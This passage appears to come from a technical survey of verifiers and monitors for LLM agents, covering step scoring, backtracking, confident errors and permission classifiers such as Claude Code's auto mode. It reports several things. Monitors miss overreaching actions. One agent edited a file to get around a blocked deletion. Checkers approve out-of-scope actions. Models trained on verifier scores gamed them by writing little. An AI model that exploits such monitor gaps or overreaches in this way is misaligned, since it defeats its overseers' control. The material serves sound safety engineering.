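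A fixed threshold can also confuse a hard task with a bad action. If an agent solves only 10 percent of tasks of a certain kind, a predicted success rate of 0.1 is normal for them, and a threshold of 0.2 would flag nearly every step. Zou and colleagues define the gain from checking a step as

$$\Delta_t = E\left[\max_{a \in A_t} Q(a)\right] - E[Q(a)]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$, and $A_t$ is the set of sampled actions. Like the available gain in the game experiments, this is the best result minus the average. It is zero if every action leads to a 10 percent chance of success, so a low score alone doesn't justify resampling. If half the agent's proposals lead to a 90 percent chance and half to a 10 percent chance, one sample gives 50 percent on average, while a perfect verifier choosing among three gives 80 percent.

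### Actions that can't be undone

Resampling before the agent acts leaves nothing to undo. Backtracking after an action requires restoring the earlier state, but the verifier can score the action using its result. In the website run, the result was the only sign that the move had failed.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether their effects on the outside world can be reversed. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have no exact inverse, but a later action can compensate for them. The rest are irreversible. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives sending an email, making a financial trade and administering medication as examples. A verifier can prevent harm from irreversible actions only by scoring them before the agent acts.

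Backtracking needs care even when actions are reversible. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a web agent that rebuilds an earlier state in a second browser tab, replays the actions there and compares each page with a saved snapshot. It switches to the rebuilt state only if every page matches.

The agent's notes can also become wrong after a rollback. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file, the tests fail, and the system restores the file. The lesson that the tests need this file is still useful, but a note that the file is missing is now false. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore stores reusable lessons separately from claims about the current state. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint can contain work that nobody has validated. If that work is faulty, going back to the latest checkpoint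 may restore the error.

### A small verifier for coding agents

Zou and colleagues avoid rollbacks by scoring each action before the agent carries it out. Their verifier, SWE-Verifier, is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 30,000 scored actions from 6,000 steps. Its best version writes a checklist for the proposed action, then uses it to score the action from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the agent samples more actions and carries out the highest-scoring one.

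They tested it on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7. Cost is relative to the agent without a verifier, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Steps where it compares actions | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 75.47 ± 1.40% | 1.00 |
| Trained 4B verifier, selected steps | 3.43% | 77.20 ± 0.87% | 1.09 |
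| Untrained 4B verifier, selected steps | 12.61% | 76.93 ± 1.21% | 1.20 |
| 4B model, every step | 100% | 76.40 ± 0.69% | 2.26 |
| Agent's own model, every step | 100% | 75.27 ± 1.86% | 3.35 |
| Agent's own model chooses among three full runs | – | 75.85 ± 0.87% | 3.50 |
| Perfect choice among three full runs | – | 82.20% | 3.00 |

The saving over uniform checking is convincing, since selective checking solved at least as many tasks for a third to a half of the cost. The improvement over no checking is less certain, because it is about nine tasks out of 500 and the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. Assuming three runs per method, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold on 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may favour their method.

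A second agent provides a cleaner test because the verifier was not trained on its actions and the threshold was not tuned for it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective checking raised the success rate from 72.60 to 74.27 percent at 1.13 times the cost, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors under the same assumption. Checking every step with the agent's own model gave 72.67 percent at 3.99 times the cost. Given the gains with both agents, selective checking probably has a real but small benefit.

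The cost figures treat the small verifier as free because it runs locally. But it scores every proposed action, and its best version makes two calls per action. If each call cost 2 percent as much as an agent step, the overhead would rise from 9 to about 13 percent. That would still be far below the cost of uniform checking, but a developer with many long runs should measure the verifier's actual cost.

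Training mainly made the verifier compare actions less often. With the untrained verifier, the agent solved almost as many tasks, but the verifier compared actions at nearly four times as many steps. Checking more often could also lower the success rate. On the 202-task subset, the agent with a simpler trained verifier solved 72.3 percent of tasks when the verifier compared actions at 0.47 percent of steps, but only 67.2 percent when it compared them at every step, slightly below the 68.5 percent solved with no verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier had learned from very different actions, while the agent's own samples often differ only slightly.

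### Which steps to score

An earlier study in the same paper compared simple rules for choosing which steps to check. The agent's own model chose among five actions, and another model classified each step by its purpose. Checking only closing steps, where the agent declares the work finished, covered 4 percent of steps, and the agent solved 76.6 percent of tasks. Checking every fifth step covered 21 percent of steps, and the agent solved 75.0 percent of tasks. It solved 76.0 percent with every step checked and 75.5 percent with none checked.

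The study can't reliably rank the rules because it ran each one only once, and the gap between checking closing steps and checking every fifth step was eight tasks. The agent's score without a verifier had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, or seven tasks. The study does show how a closing step can go wrong. In four runs of a task about parsing units, the agent found the right repair, regenerated a parser file and passed its local checks. In two of those runs, it then left the regenerated file out of the final patch while tidying up, and the submission failed.

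Checks at the end of a run can catch this kind of damage, but they come too late to help when the agent misdiagnoses the problem while exploring the code. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 35 of 47 failed runs had their largest drop in chance of success at or before the first edit. The action that caused the drop was usually an ordinary read, which a verifier looking for suspicious commands would probably approve.

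Choosing perfectly among three runs raised the solve rate by 6.7 points over the average single run, while SWE-Verifier gained 1.7 points, so there is still room for improvement. The 6.7-point gain isn't a strict upper limit for step checks, because an agent that chooses better actions could solve tasks that fail in all three runs.

Telling the agent about the verifier hurt its performance, and the effect was larger than that of any selection rule. When the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was told to make them diverse, it solved only 69 to 70 percent of tasks. Having to invent alternatives seems to have disrupted how it normally explored and repaired code.

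### How small errors build up

Every learned verifier makes errors. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show that even small errors can add up over a long answer. They study a model that writes an answer piece by piece while a verifier estimates each partial answer's chance of success. The goal is to produce successful answers in the same proportions as the model would if it kept only its successes.

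If the verifier is exact, a simple rule achieves this. The system chooses each next piece $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\hat{V}(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's own probability and $\hat{V}(y)$ is the verifier's score after adding $y$.

Suppose a model writes 100 letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and an answer succeeds if it contains no c. Every successful answer should be equally likely. Suppose also that the verifier overrates partial answers ending in a by 10 percent. At each step, the system will then choose a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent. Each error is small, but they compound, so an answer of 100 a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be.

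In another of their examples, the verifier lags by one step, so each score reflects the previous choice and ignores the current one. The score can't help the system make a choice, but it shows afterwards whether the choice was good. The system can use that information only if it can backtrack.

### A random walk that can go back

The VGB algorithm can also erase the last piece. At each partial answer, it assigns each possible next piece the weight given above, and assigns going back one piece the weight $\hat{V}(\text{current})$. It then chooses among these moves at random, in proportion to their weights. Half the time it stays where it is instead, a technical step that makes the random walk converge.

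A two-letter version shows why this works. The final score is exact, with 1 for *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, and 0 for any string containing *c*. After one letter, the true chance of success is 2/3 for both *a* and *b*, but the verifier scores *a* at 1 and *b* at the correct 2/3.

A system that only moves forward chooses "a" as the first letter 60 percent of the time. It then produces "aa" and "ab" 30 percent of the time each, and "ba" and "bb" 20 percent each, when each of the four should appear 25 percent of the time.

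VGB also moves to a more often than to b, but it goes back from a more often than from b. At a, the weights are 1/3 each for aa and ab and 1 for going back, so it goes back 60 percent of the time. At b, the weights are 1/3 for each of the two forward moves and 2/3 for going back, so it goes back 50 percent of the time. In the long run, the two effects cancel, and the walk visits all four successful answers equally often.

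The bias cancels only if the walk continues long enough. The version in the experiments stops at the first complete answer to save time, so in this example it would remove roughly half of the bias, producing aa and ab about 27 percent of the time each and ba and bb about 23 percent each.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first assumes that the final score is exact and that every other score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true chance of success. For an answer with $H$ pieces, a walk of roughly $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves then produces complete answers in almost the right proportions, and the verifier's errors no longer build up with the answer's length. A walk may end on an incomplete answer, so the system may have to repeat it about $H$ times.

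This assumption is strong because, if an answer can only succeed or fail, the verifier must score a lost state at exactly zero, its true chance of success. The second guarantee requires the scores to be accurate only on average over good answers and doesn't need an exact final score. But it ensures only that most good answers won't become far too rare, and its bound on the number of moves grows with $H^5$.

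The experiments were small, including bracket sequences of 32 tokens and short Python test cases written by a model with half a billion parameters. VGB usually matched the intended mix of answers better than a forward-only system, but it mostly needed more computation. An agent that followed the same walk would also have to restore its environment at every backward move, and with 100 steps it might make thousands of moves. The theory supports going back when later evidence lowers a score, but VGB isn't a practical controller for most agents.

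### When search finds the verifier's mistakes

Choosing the action with the highest score favours actions that the verifier overrates. Suppose one candidate can still succeed and has a true score of 1, the others cannot and have a true score of 0, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single bad candidate outscores the good one 24 percent of the time, but with nine bad candidates, at least one outscores it 66 percent of the time, because one of the nine is likely to have a large error in its favour.

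Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this effect in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, for searches that repeatedly keep the best partial solutions. Keeping several instead of one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because more errors have to coincide before the search loses every good candidate. Their method keeps a set of candidates that score well and also differ from one another. In mathematics tests, it improved verifier-guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

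*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat plain repeated sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew. Training a model to maximise the verifier's score puts even more optimisation pressure on that score. When Tiwari and colleagues trained models this way on competition problems, the models reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. The model trained with a verifier that looks for errors learned to write very little, since text with no substance contains few mistakes.

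Choosing among three actions is much less likely to favor one the verifier overrates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that success rates on customer-service and command-line tasks kept rising as the agent sampled up to nine actions per step. A developer can test for the problem by increasing the number of candidates and comparing the verifier's average score with the actual success rate. If the score rises while success stays flat or falls, the extra samples are mostly adding actions that the verifier overrates.

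### When to stop retrying

Retrying until the verifier accepts an action is dangerous in a lost state, where no action can succeed, because the verifier may eventually give a high score to a useless action and the agent will continue. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of actions in that state, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty.

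Repeated rejection is evidence that the state is lost. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is, and that half of all samples pass in a sound state but only 5 percent pass in a lost one. The chance that the state is lost rises to 43 percent after three rejections and 73 percent after five. Samples from one model are rarely independent, so these figures overstate the evidence, but they still support resampling only a few times before backtracking further.

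Going back one step may not be enough if the agent made its wrong assumption much earlier. The alternative is to restart the whole task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* recommends this when

$$R(B-t) - V_t \ge \mu$$

where $V_t$ is the chance of success from the current state, $R(B-t)$ is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining steps, and $\mu$ is a safety margin. A restart becomes less attractive as the budget runs out, even if the current run is going badly.

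The researchers applied this rule with a margin of 10 percentage points to 30 failed runs and restarted each one eight times. The fresh runs succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing the original runs. The rule triggered a restart after only seven steps on average. But measuring $V_t$ took hundreds of test continuations per run, so the result shows what an accurate verifier could achieve.

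Restarting at the first mistake a language model flagged lowered the estimated success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with never restarting. The two newest models flagged mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, so a restart would often have discarded work that was about to succeed. Before letting a verifier trigger restarts, a developer therefore needs to know how often it gives low scores in runs that succeed.

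## Covering steps that are wrong but look confident

Resampling, backtracking and restarting all depend on a trigger. A trigger based on uncertainty doesn't fire when the agent is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low, so even a perfect check can't catch that error because it never runs.

### The ceiling on recall

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 contain harmful errors. The uncertainty signal is high at 200 steps, which include 30 of the errors, and low at the other 800, which include the remaining 20. In other words, 40 percent of the errors are confidently wrong steps. If a developer checks all 200 uncertain steps and repairs 90 percent of the errors there, that removes 27 of the 50 errors, or 54 percent. In general, if a share $c$ of errors is confident and the check repairs a share $r$ of the errors it covers, the trigger can remove at most

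$$(1-c)\,r$$

of the errors. Raising the repair rate from 90 to 100 percent would lift the total only from 54 to 60 percent. A second trigger that found half of the confident errors would lift it to 72 percent.

Lowering the threshold for checking also raises the maximum share of errors the system can catch, but it brings the system closer to checking every step. In this example, errors make up 15 percent of the uncertain steps and only 2.5 percent of the confident ones. Repairing one error therefore takes about 7 checks among the uncertain steps and about 44 among the confident ones. If checks do no harm and cost 1 dollar each, checking the confident steps is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 44 dollars.

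### How common confident errors are

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project. Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including first-token probability and semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as confident.

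Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the certainty of Mistral's wrong answers. About 20 percent of the basic model's wrong answers had a certainty of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about the same share of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share of confident errors, 9 to 43 percent. Some methods that reduced errors well on average did disproportionately badly on confident ones. Both studies cover only questions the model could answer correctly, so they leave out errors caused by false information the model had learned.

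Semantic entropy can't detect consistent false beliefs either. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed the method to find wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples, for example, the entropy is zero.

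Even so, it predicted errors of all kinds with an average AUROC of 0.79, better than the alternatives in the study. This suggests that many of the errors were arbitrary. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and later training methods may have changed the proportion of arbitrary errors.

### Where confident errors come from

The simplest source of confident errors is a false belief the model learned in training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a controller that looks up information only when the model's entropy is high. If the model has learned a popular misquotation, its entropy is low, and the controller skips the search that could have corrected the error.

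A misread instruction can have the same effect over many steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to list a company's "churned users". The agent assumed this meant people who hadn't logged in for 30 days, but the company defined the term differently. Entropy might be high when the agent chooses the definition, but it could be low from then on because each later query follows from that choice.

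Stale or misleading tool output can also produce confident errors. In another of their examples, someone renames the columns of a database, and the agent keeps writing queries with the old names. Some queries fail visibly, but others return wrong results without an error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a simple probe of a model's activations detected corrupted material in its context almost perfectly, although the model's stated confidence was uninformative. The probe didn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong, so its better use is to trigger a check of the input.

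Training can also make wrong answers look more certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards often scores answers this way. Damani, Puri and colleagues found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links larger drops in entropy during training to worse calibration. Suppose a model picks a wrong action 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If training raises the wrong action's share to 88 percent, the entropy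 falls to 0.53 bits, and a check triggered by entropy above 0.6 bits no longer runs.

Developers who train their own models can reduce the problem by also rewarding accurate confidence. For example, they can subtract the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model that is right 60 percent of the time then loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60 percent and 0.40 if it states 100 percent. Damani and colleagues prove that a combined reward of this general kind can produce answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict during training. They train for each separately and report better calibration than a standard method, with the same accuracy.

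### Agents' estimates of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence about whole tasks. Three models attempted 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the code but not run the tests. It gave estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after the patch was finished. In another version of the final review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs first.

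| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate 25, 50 and 75% through | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67, 63, 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87, 80, 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58, 37, 17% | 61% | 47% |

Confidence estimates fell by similar amounts during successful and failing runs, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have interrupted both. Seeing the finished patch didn't help either. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, although the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

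Asking reviewers to look for bugs partly countered this overconfidence. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a book identifier to the list of fields the software fetched. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 percent after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output. Across all models, the share of failing patches that reviewers rated at least 70 percent likely to succeed fell from 72 to 45 percent, while the cost of a review rose from 23 to 52 cents.

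The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12 points), so it made GPT less confident but no better at spotting failures. Estimates fell further on failing patches than on working ones for both Gemini (18 points compared with 5) and Claude (16 compared with 8). A trigger needs this kind of difference, but neither difference was statistically significant.

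### What recalibration can fix

A developer can correct a uniform bias like GPT's without a new prompt. *Recalibration* uses past results to convert each stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it. Platt scaling, a common method, reduced the average gap between GPT's estimates and its actual success rate to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

However, Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58. An estimator that gave every task a 35 percent chance would also be well calibrated for GPT, but it couldn't separate failures from successes.

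Recalibration helps a trigger with a fixed threshold but not one that ranks steps. Suppose a developer wants to check every step with more than a 10 percent chance of error, and the agent states 95 percent confidence on steps that go wrong 20 percent of the time. The trigger skips these steps until recalibration raises their estimated chance of error from 5 to 20 percent, after which it flags them all.

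The order in which steps are checked can change if the developer considers other information along with confidence, such as the type of action. Suppose database writes at 95 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, while file reads at 90 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. Recalibrating each type separately would move the writes ahead of the reads.

### When the checker shares the error

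Having a second model check confident steps helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

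Suppose each model accepts 10 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims get past both models, so the second model catches 90 percent of the false claims that the first one accepts. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 3.7 percent get past both, and the second model catches only 63 percent of those the first one accepts.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using two methods to read their internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A developer should therefore give more weight to a checker's accuracy than to its family.

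Larger comparisons also show that models' errors overlap extensively. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some sentences were ambiguous, so some of the errors may be defensible.

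Adding more models can't fix an error they all make. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that if every model is wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no vote among their answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. In one test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only about 2.3 percent. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, so the true share may be lower.

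A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it misses |
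|---|---|---|
| Tests and queries to the environment | Any mismatch the test covers, whatever the model believes | Anything outside the test, or a misreading built into it |
| Verifier with different training | Errors particular to the agent's model | Errors both models make |
| Verifier with different information | Beliefs that the information contradicts | Errors in the information itself |
| Review of stated assumptions at the start | Misread instructions | Errors that arise later |
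| Mandatory checks at fixed points | Confident errors that are visible at those points | Errors between checks, and errors the checker shares |
| Randomly chosen checks | A known share of all steps, however confident | Most errors, and errors the checker shares |

Catching confident errors often requires both mandatory or random checks, which reach steps an uncertainty trigger would skip, and tests or better-informed verifiers, which can find errors other checks would miss. In the 50-error example, suppose a checker built on the agent's own model repairs 90 percent of uncertain errors but only 30 percent of confident ones, because it is prone to the same mistakes. Checking only the uncertain steps would remove 54 percent of all errors, and checking all 1,000 steps would raise that to only 66 percent. A test against the environment that repaired 90 percent of both kinds would remove 90 percent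 of all errors if it ran at every step, but still only 54 percent if an uncertainty trigger decided when to run it.

A test is independent only if its standard comes from outside the agent. If the agent writes its own tests for the list of churned users, the tests will probably use the same 30-day definition as the list. Asking the company to confirm the definition at the start would catch the error.

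*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimated where such measures could help in 95 failed runs. Only 13 of the faults arose during task setup, so reviewing assumptions at the start isn't enough. However, a written record of the goal and constraints also gives later checks a standard for judging the work.

In 72 percent of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the false belief before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. A separate verifier told to look for such evidence might catch many confident errors, even without new information. These percentages come from a language model's assessment of finished runs, and nobody tested the remedies in live runs.

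Fixed checks work well when a quick query can reveal the problem, as a git status query would have done in the website run.

Random checks are mainly useful for estimating how many errors the trigger misses. They are a poor way to repair errors, because in the 50-error example, checking 40 of the 800 confident steps would find one error on average.

Once a check finds a confident error, resampling from the same state probably won't fix it, because most new samples will repeat the error. In 31 percent of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty belief or state. They judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The response therefore has to give the agent the evidence the check found and correct any notes or plans that rest on the false belief.

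## Flagging steps by the damage they could do

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work) in a git repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. If the agent is confident, an uncertainty trigger will let the command through. A *stakes-based trigger* flags the command because of what it could destroy, however confident the agent is. It can also flag actions that could disclose private data or commit the user to something, such as a payment.

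Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example, adapted from the company's incident log. How serious the deletion is depends on whether anyone has a copy of the branches, how many match the pattern, whether some belong to colleagues, and whether the user meant only the branches on their own computer. More generally, the trigger has to determine whether an action can be undone, how broad it is, whom it affects, and whether the user authorised it.

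Harm and authorisation need separate scores, because a user may knowingly order a destructive action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two scales from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade past sessions, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

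### One command, different damage

The text of a command often isn't enough to classify it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and compiles a program again. In one project, "clean" deletes only the build folder, but in another, the project's settings make it delete the source code and the git history.

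Similarly, pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one can be a leak. Anthropic now gives its classifier the destination of a push. It also provides the state of the repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. Adding this kind of context was the main improvement after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

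Wu and colleagues go further and run each command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network off, and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

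The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With the report, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0 percent of the twins. Without it, the model blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. The researchers designed these tasks so that the model couldn't tell from the command text which were dangerous, which favours Caper. On a broader benchmark, replacing Claude Code's own classifier with Caper cut harmful outcomes from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. Caper also can't preview an action whose effects occur elsewhere, such as sending an email.

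### How many actions are irreversible

If few of an agent's actions are irreversible, it is practical for a developer to check each irreversible one thoroughly. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, based on each call's context. Claude judged 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

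The share of runs that contain an irreversible action is probably much higher than the share of calls. If such actions were spread evenly, 55 percent of runs with 100 calls would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that figure. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share may be higher in other fields.

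Other limitations could make the estimate too high or too low. Claude judged calls one at a time, so it could miss a series of reversible actions that together do lasting damage. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real consequences. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves, and the sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

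Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most do no harm. Shutting down a production server is reversible, but it can do damage before anyone restarts the server. So the 0.8 percent figure is only a rough guide to how many steps need a check.

### Four filters in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or edit. Its *auto mode* makes most of these decisions automatically, and by November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes four filters:

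1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands the user has already allowed, except under rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A fast classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a one-token answer, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
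4. If the fast classifier flags an action, the model judges it again, this time reasoning before it answers.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision, or tool outputs, which could contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

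Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. The fast stage alone flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching ones. The two stages together flagged only 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of the overreaching ones. With 52 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 percent miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The true rate could also be higher because the cases came from sessions where someone had noticed the problem.

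### What a flag means when danger is rare

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions that reach the classifier are dangerous. If $\pi$ is the share of dangerous actions, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

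The slow stage is itself a targeted check, since it runs on about 9 percent of the actions. It removes 95 percent of the false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action.

The 17 percent precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only 2 percent of the full pipeline's flags would be correct, and if 100 were, 68 percent would be. A precision of 17 percent is tolerable here because a false alarm usually just means the agent has to try again. It would be a bigger problem if every flag went to a person, since people already approve more than 90 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

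### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history. The error rates fit this explanation. The fast stage missed 6.6 percent of overreaching actions, and the slow stage cleared about another 10 percent that the fast stage had flagged, so 17 percent got through in total. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

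*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through 81 percent of the unsafe actions. This figure isn't comparable with the 17 percent from ordinary use, but the test exposed a gap in the second filter. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, and they made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. When the usual deletion command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that listed the stored items instead. The classifier also missed 70 percent of the unsafe actions it did judge.

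*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in three products. The checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 54, 93 and 80 percent of out-of-scope actions, respectively. But they had little chance of blocking most of these actions, because 132 of the 143 broke rules that neither the user nor any tool output had stated, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files.

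Adding a short statement of scope to each request cut the miss rates to between 8 and 26 percent and reduced false blocks. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so a real user's statements would be less complete. Still, stating permissions at the start looks more promising than using a stronger checker, which brought no consistent improvement.

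Information about the target helped checkers only once the rules were explicit, since a job's owner, for example, matters only if the rules mention ownership. In a common test procedure, the miss rate under the original requests stayed at about 60 percent when checkers were shown the tool outputs. When the scope was stated, showing them the outputs cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent.

A checker can also recognise that an action is unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one test with explicit scope, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A developer therefore has to decide whether the checker should block an action solely because it is unauthorised.

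### Other deployed rules

In Codex, an agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action that would leave it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Checking whether an action would leave the sandbox takes almost no computation, but harmful actions inside the sandbox get no review.

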